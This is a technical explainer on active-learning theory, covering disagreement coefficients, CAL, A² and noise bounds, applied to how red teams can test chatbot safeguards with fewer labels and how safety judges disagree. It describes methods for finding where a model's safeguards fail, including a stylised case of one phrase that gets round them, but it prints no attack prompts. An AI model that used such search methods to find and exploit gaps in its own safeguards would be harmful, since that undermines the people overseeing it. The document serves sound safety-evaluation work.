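Let *h*\* be the true rule and B(*h*\*, *r*) the set of classifiers in the class that differ from it on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. Let DIS stand for the inputs on which some two members of a set disagree. The coefficient at target error ε is

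θ(ε) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r over all r > ε

with a minimum of 1. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it as how much of the space is still ambiguous among classifiers with error at most *r*, relative to *r*.

On the percentile scale, a threshold with error at most *r* lies within *r* of the true one. These thresholds can disagree only about inputs in a band of width 2*r*, so θ is at most 2. For example, if each threshold mislabels at most 1,000 of 100,000 candidates, together they can disagree about at most roughly 2,000. At the other extreme, θ(ε) can be as high as 1/ε, in which case the remaining classifiers may all be nearly perfect even though, for every input, some of them disagree about the label.

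Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz give a short proof that a small coefficient leads to few labels. The proof assumes that the class H has finitely many classifiers and uses a version of CAL that labels *k* random contested inputs at a time. Let Δ be the share of inputs in the current disagreement region.

- The true rule is among the survivors, so a survivor can be wrong only inside the region. If its overall error is above Δ/(2θ), it mislabels more than 1/(2θ) of the region.
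- The chance that *k* random labels from the region all miss this classifier's mistakes is at most e^(−k/2θ). With *k* = 2θ · ln(n|H|/δ), the chance that any classifier this bad survives the batch is at most δ/n, where *n* is the number of batches.
- The classifiers that remain have error at most Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, they disagree on at most θ times that, or Δ/2.

Each batch therefore halves the region, and log₂(1/ε) batches shrink it to ε. The total number of labels is about

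2θ · ln(n|H|/δ) · log₂(1/ε)

For 1,000 possible thresholds, an error of 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to ten batches of 49, or 490 labels. The passive-learning formula for finite classes gives about 9,900. Both formulas are very cautious, since the numbers of labels actually needed are about 15 and 3,000, respectively.

For a class with VC dimension *d*, which may be infinite in size, Wiener and colleagues quote a bound for CAL from Hanneke's work:

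c · θ(ε) · [d · ln(e·θ(ε)) + ln(log₂(1/ε)/δ)] · log₂(1/ε)

The last factor again counts halvings. The number of labels per halving grows with the coefficient at the front, because in a wide region each bad classifier errs on only a small share of the inputs, so ruling it out takes more labels. The term with *d* replaces ln|H|. It is larger for a more flexible class, which has more bad classifiers to eliminate. The other term in the brackets spreads the permitted failure probability δ over all the halvings, and *c* is the same constant for every problem.

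The standard bound on passive learning's label count grows in proportion to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. CAL replaces most of the 1/ε with θ(ε), so it saves many labels when θ(ε) is far below 1/ε. Wiener and colleagues also prove a converse for the typical case where passive learning needs labels at least in proportion to 1/ε. In that case, CAL's label count grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε) only if θ(ε) also grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε).

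### Values for other classes

Wiener and colleagues collect coefficients for several classes. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) adds the first explicit bound for decision trees. The table leaves out constant factors except where it gives a number, and no entry can exceed 1/ε.

| Classifiers | Inputs | Disagreement coefficient |
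|---|---|---|
| One threshold on a score | any continuous distribution | at most 2 |
| *k* evenly spaced unsafe bands on a score | uniform | about 4*k* |
| Linear classifiers through the origin, *k* features | uniform on a sphere | about π√*k* |
| Linear classifiers, *k* features | mixtures of Gaussians | at most (ln 1/ε)^(*k*−1) |
| Decision trees of depth *d* | *n* points on a regular grid | at most (ln *n*)^*d* |

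Of these examples, the linear classifiers are the closest to a practical safety classifier. A common design turns each prompt into a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, called an embedding, and fits a linear rule to them. For 1,000 features, π√*k* is about 99, barely below 100, the highest value the coefficient can take at a target error of 1 percent. For inputs on a sphere, a direct calculation shows that linear classifiers that each err on at most 1 percent of inputs can disagree on about 68 percent of them. CAL might therefore still request labels for two out of three inputs when every remaining classifier is already 99 percent accurate. It starts to save many labels only at lower error rates. At 0.1 percent error, the disagreement region is about 8 percent of inputs.

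The bound for Gaussian mixtures depends on the error only through a logarithm, but that logarithm is raised to a power that grows with the number of features. With ten features and an error of 0.001, (ln 1/ε)⁹ is about 36 million, far above the maximum of 1,000. Such a bound describes what happens as the error approaches zero and is not useful at the accuracies a red team would aim for.

A decision tree sorts prompts by testing one feature at a time, such as the language or the type of request. The bound of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues requires that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the inputs fill a regular grid, with every combination of feature values present. They prove that neither condition can be dropped. If a tree may test a feature twice, it can isolate a thin slice of the inputs, and the coefficient is at least of order *n* to the power 1/(number of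 features). If the features rise and fall together, so that all inputs lie on a diagonal, the coefficient can be of order *n*, which is as bad as possible. Features of real prompts are often correlated, so a team couldn't assume that the grid condition holds.

Even on a perfect grid, the pool would have to be huge for the label bound to guarantee savings. The bound for their algorithm, which also handles classes without a perfect classifier, contains the factor (ln *n*)^(2*d*+2). For trees of depth 2 and 100,000 prompts, this factor alone is about 2.3 million. It is smaller than the number of prompts only when the pool has more than about 24 million prompts.

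*Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) proves a guarantee for neural networks, assuming that the probability of each label varies smoothly across inputs. With a suitably chosen set of networks, the learner needs close to the fewest labels that any method could guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors and the disagreement coefficient. However, that minimum grows as a power of 1/ε rather than logarithmically. The paper notes that this doesn't match practice, where networks often become fairly accurate after a few labels. Zhu obtains exponential savings for networks by letting them abstain on uncertain inputs for a fixed penalty. This might suit a content filter that can pass doubtful prompts to a person.

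### Where the saving disappears

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards either hold in all of 100 equally common languages or fail in exactly one. If they in fact hold everywhere, each of the 100 classifiers that predict failure in one language, such as "fails in Thai", is wrong about only 1 percent of inputs. Together these classifiers put every input in dispute, so the coefficient is 100. To be sure that no language fails, any method has to test all 100, and the order makes no difference. CAL never tests a language twice, whereas a passive learner would need about 760 random labels to cover every language with 95 percent confidence.

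*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) generalizes this pattern with a measure called the star number. The star number is the largest *s* for which there are *s* inputs, a central classifier, and, for each input, another classifier that differs from the central one on that input but on none of the others. In the language example, the central classifier is "holds everywhere" and *s* is 100.

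Thresholds have a star number of 2, because changing the label of an input far from the threshold also changes the labels of all the inputs in between. If the unsafe inputs form a band on the score, the star number is infinite, because a narrow enough band can contain any one prompt and no others. It is also infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features.

Hanneke and Yang prove that, with perfect labels, the number of labels needed in the worst case grows only as log(1/ε) when the star number is finite. When the star number is infinite, it grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, as in passive learning. These limits apply to every active-learning algorithm, not just CAL. They also prove that the largest disagreement coefficient over all input distributions and true rules equals the star number.

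A team may not face the worst case. For example, linear classifiers have an infinite star number, but their disagreement coefficient is moderate when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. However, *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) describes a bad case that red teams could easily meet. The unsafe inputs form a rectangle in a plane, and every test so far has come back safe. Any untested point could lie in a tiny unsafe rectangle that contains no tested points, so every untested point is still contested and CAL labels everything it draws. A team testing a well-defended model is in much the same position until it finds its first failure, which can take a very long time if failures are rare.

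Assuming a minimum failure size can restore a guarantee. If every unsafe band covers at least a fraction *w* of the score range, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is between roughly 2/*w* and 2/*w* + 2. A team with good reason to believe that no band is narrower than 1 percent of the range could use a star number of 200 to 202 instead of infinity. Such a minimum would be harder to justify for jailbreaks, which can depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

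A safety classifier may also have to meet its target error for each of several user groups. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier bound for this problem that depends on the square of the largest coefficient among the groups. One group with a large coefficient can therefore worsen the bound for all of them, and the active learner may need more labels than a passive one.

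### Choosing the most informative test

CAL requests labels for all contested inputs equally readily, however few classifiers each label is likely to eliminate. Suppose 1,000 equally plausible classifiers survive. Labeling an input that divides them 500 to 500 will eliminate half of them, while labeling one that divides them 999 to 1 will almost certainly eliminate just one.

With this caution, CAL never needs more labels than a passive learner that sees the same inputs, and it doesn't require an estimate of how plausible each classifier is. But it can be very wasteful. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an abstract example that is easy to adapt to red-teaming. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 phrases gets round a chatbot's safeguards, and it works wherever it appears. The pool contains 1,024 short prompts with one phrase each, and ten long prompts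 with 512 phrases each, arranged so that the long prompts' ten results give the number of the working phrase in binary.

All 1,034 prompts are contested at the start. CAL chooses among them at random and typically tests about 90 short prompts before it reaches a long one. A learner that looks for the most even split finishes after testing the ten long prompts.

Such a learner gives each classifier a weight. For each input, it adds up the weight of the classifiers that predict the less popular label, and it tests the input where this minority share is largest. With perfect labels, it then discards the classifiers that were wrong and repeats. Price and Zhou explain why this rule, which they credit to Sanjoy Dasgupta, is never far from the best strategy. Suppose some method can identify the true rule in *m* tests. If every input had a minority share far below 1/*m*, all *m* tests would probably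 return the majority label, and the method could not tell the classifiers apart. So unless one classifier already has most of the weight, some input must have a minority share of at least about 1/(10*m*). Testing that input removes at least that share of the classifiers when the label is typical and more when it is surprising, so the learner needs on the order of *m* · log|H| tests in total.

Price and Zhou add a version that tolerates some wrong labels. It lowers the weight of a classifier that errs instead of discarding it, and it spreads its tests over several informative inputs. Their bound is again within a logarithmic factor of the best possible number of tests. They prove that always beating this factor by more than a constant is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing so is unlikely to exist.

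The guarantee compares the algorithm with the best strategy for the same problem, so it is weak when even that strategy needs many tests. In the example of 100 languages, the best strategy needs 100. The bound also includes a factor of ln|H|, which is about 14 for a million classifiers. If the best strategy needs 100 tests, the bound is then about 1,400 before constants, which is more than the 1,000 tests the team can run. The algorithm must also know the distribution of inputs and evaluate every classifier on every input, which is possible for 1,000 thresholds but not for neural networks.

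For linear classifiers, a learner can get some of the benefit with fewer labels by testing only inputs close to its current boundary. It ignores inputs far from the boundary, even if a few of the remaining classifiers still disagree on them. Lecture slides by Mohri report that this margin-based approach improves on disagreement-based learning when the input distribution is uniform or log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve). *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction* extends the idea beyond linear classifiers. Its method uses predictors with a guaranteed error rate to decide which inputs are uncertain enough to label, and it also needs fewer labels than disagreement-based methods.

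A pessimistic and an optimistic estimate are enough to run CAL, but not to find the prompt that splits the surviving classifiers most evenly, because they show only whether any of those classifiers disagree on a prompt, not how many. A team with 9,000 contested prompts and 1,000 tests would need a larger sample of plausible classifiers, whose votes it could count, to choose which prompts to test this way.

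### Applying a bound to a text classifier

To use the CAL bound, a team would first have to choose a class of classifiers and a distribution of inputs. The class of linear rules on a frozen embedding with *k* features has VC dimension *k* + 1, while the VC dimension of a language model with all its weights trainable is far larger and less certain. The distribution should match the prompts on which the team wants the classifier to be accurate, because a disagreement coefficient measured on ordinary user traffic is weak evidence about its value on deliberate attacks.

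The team could estimate the coefficient without running any new tests on the target model. An input lies in the disagreement region of B(*h*\*, *r*) exactly when some classifier in that set gives it a different label from *h*\*. The team doesn't know *h*\*, but it could train the best classifier it can as a stand-in and draw 1,000 unlabelled prompts. For each prompt, it would retrain the classifier to reverse its label for that prompt while changing as few other predictions as possible. If it could reverse 300 labels by changing no more than 1 percent of predictions each time, the ratio at *r* = 1 percent would be 30. It would repeat this for other values of *r* above the target error and take the largest ratio.

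The search might miss smaller changes that would also reverse a label, so it gives a lower limit on the coefficient, setting aside sampling error and the choice of stand-in. This limit can rule out a large saving but can't guarantee one. A fully retrainable language model can fit almost any set of labels, so the ratio would probably be close to its maximum.

Even an exact coefficient wouldn't give the team a useful estimate of how many labels it needs, because the constants in these theorems are so large. Wiener and colleagues prove a closely related bound on the number of labels CAL requests from a given number of inputs, and their proof uses a constant of about 1,800. For a single threshold and 3,700 inputs, the bound is about 310,000 labels, but CAL actually requests about 16.

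A team could learn more by replaying the method on random prompts it has already tested, perhaps on an earlier version of the target model. It would hide the labels, run its approximation of CAL, and reveal a label only when the algorithm requests one. The number of requests directly measures the saving. The team should then compare the skipped labels with the surviving classifiers' predictions. If those classifiers all predicted that a prompt was safe but its hidden label is unsafe, either the label is wrong, the class contains no perfect classifier, or the approximation missed part of the disagreement region.

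## Label savings when safety labels are noisy

Some labels are wrong by accident, because a judge misreads a response or the target model gives an unusual one, and a second run would probably correct them. Other labels come out the same every time, but no classifier in the class fits them all, as in the rare-dialect example. Theorists account for both cases with the best error ν, the error rate of the most accurate classifier in the class. In the agnostic setting, the learner aims for an error of at most ν + ε, where ε is the allowed excess error.

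### How one wrong label misleads CAL

Suppose CAL has narrowed a threshold on the percentile scale to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the true threshold is 0.6. It tests a safe prompt with a score of 0.52, but the judge labels it unsafe. CAL then discards every threshold above 0.52, including the true one. The remaining thresholds disagree only about prompts between 0.5 and 0.52, so CAL tests only those and can't detect the mistake. All of them are safe, so the estimate settles at 0.52 and mislabels the 8 percent of inputs between 0.52 and 0.6 as unsafe.

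CAL eliminates the true rule if any label it requests is wrong, although a late error does less damage because the contested range is already narrow. CAL needs about 15 labels for this problem. If 5 percent of labels are wrong at random, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of the 15 is wrong. A single error would barely affect a passive learner that picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on 3,000 labels.

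Repeating tests reduces random errors with relatively few extra labels. If the team runs each test five times and takes the majority verdict, and the errors are independent, the chance that any of the 15 verdicts is wrong falls to about 1.7 percent. This takes 75 labels. Repetition doesn't help if the judge misreads the rubric in the same way each time, or if the class contains no perfect rule.

A learner can need many labels even when the labels are perfectly repeatable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that come from a fixed rule outside the class. It cites an earlier proof by Ben-David and Urner that a passive learner can then need labels in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the excess error, as with random noise, if two classifiers in the class can differ on arbitrarily many inputs. Thresholds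 on a continuous score meet that condition. At an excess error of 1 percent, 1/ε² is 10,000, compared with 100 for the 1/ε that applies when the class contains a perfect rule.

### Elimination by confidence bounds

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, introduced the first active-learning algorithm that works with arbitrary noise. Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), follows CAL but needs much stronger evidence to discard a classifier:

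1. It draws a batch of random inputs from the disagreement region and requests all their labels.
2. It measures each surviving classifier's error rate on the batch and puts a lower and an upper confidence bound around it.
3. It discards a classifier only if its lower bound is above some other classifier's upper bound.
4. It recomputes the disagreement region from the survivors and starts again.

For three classifiers measured on a batch of 400 labels, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, puts all three true error rates within 7.7 percentage points of the measured ones with 95 percent confidence.

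| Classifier | Mistakes in 400 | Measured error | Bounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 2.3% to 17.7% | kept |
| B | 60 | 15% | 7.3% to 22.7% | kept |
| C | 120 | 30% | 22.3% to 37.7% | discarded |

CAL would have discarded all three. In A², one wrong label moves a measured error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

According to *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024), each round of A² at least halves the disagreement region, as in CAL. But the rounds stop sooner, so A² finishes by labelling one more batch and choosing the remaining classifier with the lowest estimated error. It saves many labels only if the disagreement coefficient is finite and the noise is low enough. For a single threshold, A² keeps its logarithmic label count as long as the target excess error ε is more than 16 times the best error ν. A team could therefore aim for an excess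 error of 2 percent if the best error is 0.1 percent, but no useful target meets this condition if the best error is 10 percent. For linear classifiers with *k* features and inputs uniform on a sphere, ε has to exceed about √*k* times ν, or 32 times for 1,000 features.

Hanneke (2011) notes in *Rates of convergence in active learning* that A² at least never reduces error significantly more slowly than a passive learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes. A team rarely knows ν in advance, so it can't calculate the right batch size. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) solves this with a doubling procedure that enlarges the batch until the estimates are precise enough.

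A² still permanently discards classifiers and has to keep track of the rest. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) doesn't use a version space. For each new input, the learner finds its best classifier and the best one that gives the opposite label. If the two make almost equally many mistakes, it requests the label. The wider the gap, the less likely it is to request the label, but the probability never falls to zero. A label requested with probability 1/20 counts 20 times in later error estimates, to represent the similar inputs the learner skipped. A red team using this method would keep running a few tests on prompts that its good classifiers agree about.

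### The price of noise

When labels are noisy, the disagreement region eventually stops shrinking, because classifiers slightly worse than the best one are hard to rule out. A rough calculation gives the number of labels needed after that point.

- Where two classifiers differ, one of them is wrong. A classifier with error at most ν + ε therefore differs from the best one on at most 2ν + ε of inputs.
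- By the definition of the disagreement coefficient θ, all such classifiers together can disagree on a share *R* of inputs that is at most about 2θν.
- Within that region, the best classifier's error rate is at most ν/*R*, and an overall difference of ε becomes a difference of ε/*R*. Detecting it takes about (ν/*R*) / (ε/*R*)² = ν*R*/ε² labels for each unit of VC dimension, which is 2θν²/ε².

Adding the cost of the earlier halvings gives the usual bound for a class of VC dimension *d*, without constants and some logarithmic factors:

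θ · d · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))

A passive learner samples from all inputs, so *R* is 1 and its bound is d · (ν/ε² + 1/ε).

Matti Kääriäinen, and later Beygelzimer and co-authors, proved that no active learner can avoid the term ν²/ε² in general. To see why, suppose a fifth of all prompts are borderline questions about drug doses, and the target model answers them unsafely in either 47.5 or 52.5 percent of runs. The class lets the learner call the whole group safe or the whole group unsafe, and the other prompts are easy. The right choice has an error of 0.095 and the wrong one an error of 0.105, so to get an excess error below 0.01, the learner has to find out which rate is true.

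Telling the two rates apart with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,080 labels on dose questions. An active learner can request only those labels, while a passive learner draws a dose question one time in five and so needs about 5,400 labels in total. Choosing among the dose questions more carefully would not reduce the 1,080, because each one gives the same weak evidence.

For a best error ν of 0.1 and an excess error ε of 0.01, the leading terms are ν/ε² = 1,000 for passive learning and ν²/ε² = 100 for active learning. Their ratio is 1/ν, or 10, but it is five in the example because the leading terms omit constants. With perfect labels, the threshold problem took about 3,000 labels with passive learning and 15 with active learning, and the ratio kept growing as the target became stricter. With noise of this kind, halving ε quadruples both counts, so the ratio stays at 10.

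The factor θ can almost cancel even that saving. At an error of ν + ε, θ can't exceed 1/(ν + ε), which is about 9 here. It reaches this maximum for linear classifiers with 1,000 features and inputs uniform on a sphere, because classifiers that differ from the best one on 11 percent of inputs can together disagree with it on practically every input. The leading term for active learning is then about 900, against 1,000 for passive learning.

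A team can avoid much of the extra labeling by accepting an error within some factor of the best possible, so that ε grows with ν. If it accepts an error of 0.15 when 0.1 is possible, ε is 0.05 and ν²/ε² is only 4. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues use this kind of target for decision trees, and under their assumptions about the tree and the grid of inputs, the number of labels grows only as a power of a logarithm.

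### Noise that leaves large savings

Kääriäinen's lower bound relies on labels that are nearly coin flips. Write η(*x*) for the probability that a test of input *x* gives the label unsafe. Massart noise, also called bounded noise, rules out coin flips by requiring

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every input x

for some fixed γ above zero. With γ = 0.4, each label matches the more likely verdict at least 90 percent of the time. The class must also contain the best possible rule, which calls an input unsafe exactly when that is the more likely verdict.

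Suppose a threshold separates the two kinds of prompt, and every test has a 10 percent chance of returning the wrong label. The best error is 0.1, about the same as in the dose example, but binary search still works. If the team repeats the test seven times at each of ten steps and takes the majority label, it finds the threshold to within 0.001 with about 97 percent probability, using 70 labels. For the same precision, ν²/ε² would be 10,000. The best error alone therefore doesn't determine the saving. In the dose example, all the errors fell in one group where a wrong decision is hard to detect, whereas here they are spread evenly over all inputs, and a few repeats are enough to settle the label of any input.

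Perfect labels also satisfy the Massart condition, so classes with small label savings under perfect labels also have small savings under this condition. Red teams may also find the condition hard to meet. The 43 percent repeat rate that Gautam and colleagues found on o4-mini is an average over prompts, but it suggests that some attacks succeed about half the time, which would put γ close to zero for those prompts.

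Tsybakov noise allows such inputs as long as they are rare. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, state the condition as

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ a′ · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0

where α lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean fewer ambiguous inputs. The class must again contain the best possible rule. With α = 1/2 and a′ = 1, at most 10 percent of prompts have an unsafe rate between 40 and 60 percent, and at most 1 percent have a rate between 49 and 51 percent.

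Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved that a passive learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) labels, up to constants, closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. In Hanneke and Yang's minimax analysis, active learning lowers the exponent to 2 − 2α for every class when α is at most 1/2, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1/2, the passive count grows as 1/ε^1.5 and the active count as 1/ε. These factors are 1,000 and 100 for an excess error of 0.01, and a million and 10,000 for 0.0001. Unlike in the general noisy case, the saving keeps growing as the target error shrinks. Above α = 1/2, the saving also depends on the star number.

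Better judges and repeated runs can reduce random errors, but neither adds the best possible rule to the class. If no threshold on the risk score captures the failures in a rare dialect, both noise conditions fail even with a flawless judge.

### An improvement for every class

For almost two decades, general bounds for agnostic active learning had the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity in the leading term, so they guaranteed savings only for some classes. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes this dependence and proves that, for every class, the best achievable leading term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. It also gives an algorithm that achieves this.

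The case of two good classifiers shows why θ isn't needed. Their error rates can differ only because of inputs on which they disagree, and if both have an error close to ν, those inputs make up at most a fraction of about 2ν of the total. About (2ν)²/ε² labels from that set are enough to estimate the difference in error to within ε. The bound for A² includes θ because the algorithm samples uniformly from all inputs on which any two remaining classifiers disagree, and that set can be far larger.

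Hanneke's 2025 algorithm isolates the regions that contribute most of the variance in the error estimates. Hanneke and colleagues later used a similar strategy for passive learning. Their algorithm looks for two classifiers that both have nearly the lowest error but disagree on a large share of inputs. It moves those inputs into a separate region and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no more such pairs.

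A region built this way stays small. Suppose two classifiers each have an error on the remaining inputs within τ of the lowest possible, and they disagree on a share *p* of inputs, with *p* at least 4τ. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so their errors there add up to *p*. When the algorithm moves those inputs into the region, the pair's average error on what remains falls by *p*/2. At least one of the two classifiers now has an error below the previous minimum by at least *p*/2 − τ, which is at least *p*/4. The minimum started at ν and can't fall below zero, so the moved inputs make up at most 4ν of the total, whatever the class of classifiers.

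Within the isolated region, a learner can compare classifiers using a number of labels proportional to ν²/ε². Outside it, the remaining good classifiers differ on so few inputs that random variation hardly affects the comparison. Once τ has fallen to about ε, roughly 1/ε labels per unit of VC dimension are enough outside the region, even with random sampling.

The extra labels, up to about 1/ε, are a lower-order term, so they matter less relative to the leading term ν²/ε² as ε shrinks. For some classes no algorithm can remove this term, because a guarantee for every problem with best error up to ν must also cover problems with perfect labels, and those can need about 1/ε labels when the star number is infinite. The leading term is larger than 1/ε only when ε is below ν². With a best error of 0.1, ν² is 0.01, which equals the excess error in the worked case, so the two terms are equal.

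The table gives the number of labels per unit of VC dimension for an excess error of 0.01, with every constant set to 1. The lower-order term is log₂(1/ε) for the easy class, as it is for thresholds, and 1/ε for the hard class.

| Best error | Passive | Active, easy class | Active, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 300 | 11 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 107 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 3,100 | 907 | 1,000 |

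For the hard class, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of 5.5 when the best error is 0.1, and by a factor of about 3 when it is 0.02 or 0.3. Real constants would change these figures. Linear rules on an embedding can be this hard in the worst case. With 1,000 features, they also multiply every label count by about 1,000, which puts the total far beyond a budget of 1,000 tests.

The theorem gives limited support for testing only in the disagreement region. If every good classifier gives an input the same label, testing that input changes all their measured errors equally, so it can't help to choose between them. But this argument requires agreement among all the good classifiers in a class, not just between a strict and a lenient guard model. Hanneke's improvement also came from treating parts of the disagreement region differently, which the plain rule doesn't do. Similarly, Katz-Samuels,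 Zhang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to decide how often to sample each input, instead of sampling the region uniformly.

The guarantee also covers only excess error. If the best classifier has an error rate of 0.1, a team that meets its target may still have a classifier that mislabels about 10,000 of its 100,000 candidates, including failures that every good classifier labels as safe.

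### Coin-flip labels and abstention

Suppose that for 5 percent of prompts, the target model responds unsafely in exactly half of its runs. It doesn't matter how an ordinary classifier labels these prompts, because either label is wrong half the time. But an active learner can use most of its labels on them, which learning theorists call noise-seeking. Zhu calls a learner uncertainty-based if it requests a label whenever it can't tell whether η(*x*), the probability of an unsafe response to *x*, differs from 1/2. No number of labels can settle that question when η(*x*) is exactly 1/2. Once the learner has narrowed the real boundary to 0.1 percent of inputs, about 98 percent of the random inputs it labels will be these prompts.

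Allowing the classifier to abstain lets the learner stop testing even when it can't determine which verdict is more likely. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer. The learner repeatedly tests one prompt, or a group of interchangeable prompts, until it has a confidence interval for η that is 0.1 wide. If the interval excludes 1/2, the learner returns the more likely verdict. If the interval includes 1/2, η must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so any guess would be wrong at least 40 percent of the time, and the penalty for abstaining is no more than the expected penalty for guessing.

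By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 740 labels at 95 percent confidence, however small ε is. Without abstention, guaranteeing an excess error of 0.01 on the same prompt could take about 74,000 labels. Zhu uses a one-input problem of this kind to show that the label count need not depend on ε.

Such a method is harder to run on a large class of classifiers. According to *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), an earlier algorithm by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy must maintain a version space and repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. The 2022 method instead fits a regression model to predict η, which is a routine computation for many classes. It gets exponential savings without assuming low noise, though its error measure gives credit for abstaining. Its classifier abstains only where that is the best choice. With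 some adjustments, the method also needs close to the fewest possible labels for ordinary classification error under Massart or Tsybakov noise.

The disagreement rule tends to select noisy prompts, since a strict and a lenient classifier are likely to differ on ambiguous ones. When a prompt's labels split about evenly, the right next step depends on the source of the variation. If judges disagree about the same response, the team needs a clearer rubric, because more labels will only confirm the split. If the target model itself alternates between safe and unsafe responses, a team looking for failures has found a serious one and should record the prompt and move on, because further runs would mostly find the same failure.

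### Savings on real datasets

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, tested how label savings vary with error on 21 datasets from OpenML. They trained logistic regression models using uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the inputs with the least certain predictions. They measured data efficiency, which is the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. Datasets with a higher final error had much lower data efficiency.

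They also proved that, for a variant of the method, data efficiency eventually comes within a constant factor of one divided by the final error. The agnostic bounds give the same ratio, 1/ν. If the constant were 1, a safety classifier with a final error of 30 percent would need about a third as many labels as under random sampling, and one with a final error of 2 percent would need about a fiftieth.

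That formula may not predict how many labels a particular red team would save. In its review of later experiments, *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) cites Munjal and colleagues, who found that changing the training settings can change which method appears to work, and Ji and colleagues, who found that a method can beat random sampling at one label budget and lose to it at another.

A team can measure the random part of its label noise by running 100 prompts twice, with a fresh response and a fresh verdict each time. If 18 of the 100 pairs conflict, and all prompts are about equally noisy, each label has roughly a 10 percent chance of differing from the prompt's usual verdict. A low conflict rate wouldn't prove that the best classifier in the class has a low error, because the judge may make the same mistake both times and the class may not contain an accurate rule. To check for these problems,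 the team needs a second, more careful judge and a random sample of labelled prompts on which to measure the error of its best classifier.

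## What disagreement between safety models indicates

Two judges will sometimes disagree, just as a strict classifier and a lenient one do. Whether more tests can resolve the disagreement depends on its cause.

The classifiers may disagree because there is too little evidence. If a team has run almost no tests in Welsh, a strict and a lenient classifier can both fit its results and still disagree about every Welsh prompt. A few Welsh tests will show which one is wrong.

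Safety models may disagree because the rule they are applying is ambiguous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) used language models to judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. One user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the response gave a simplified example for teaching. OpenAI's o3 called the response a violation because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. Someone has to clarify the rule to resolve such a disagreement.

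Judges may also disagree because they apply different policies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that accurately translated a French sentence praising smoking and dismissing talk of its dangers. One guard model, MD-Judge, labeled the response unsafe, and another, YuFeng-XGuard, labeled it safe. The paper's policy treats a translation of harmful content as harmful, but a team that held a translator responsible only for accuracy would label the response safe. No test can show which policy is right, so a team has to choose one and use judges that follow it.

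The disagreement rule suits only the Welsh case. Where the safety rule is ambiguous or the policies differ, a learner can keep choosing noisy prompts and use up its budget on labels that never settle. To tell which case it faces, a team can run a handful of contested prompts and have several judges grade each response more than once. If the judges agree after reading the response, the classifiers lacked evidence. If a judge changes its own verdict between readings, the safety rule is probably unclear. If each judge repeats its verdict but the judges contradict one another, they are applying different policies or reading one rule in different ways, and the clause each judge cites should show which.

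This check assumes that judges follow the written rule, but many don't. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that took an unsafe example and deleted from the policy only the rule it violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36 percent. Rewriting an ambiguous rule won't help much if the judge mostly relies on what it learned in training.

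### Disagreement among twelve language models

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to look for unclear rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values in a pair into conflict. In one, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models also rewrote each request to lean towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers chose a varied subset of 300,000.

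Twelve models answered the requests: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. It then placed every model's answer on the scale. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations in the models' positions, one for each value.

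A scenario counts as high disagreement if the standard deviation of the models' scores is 1.5 or more. For example, if six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5. Since a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, any such scenario has at least two models three or more points apart. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

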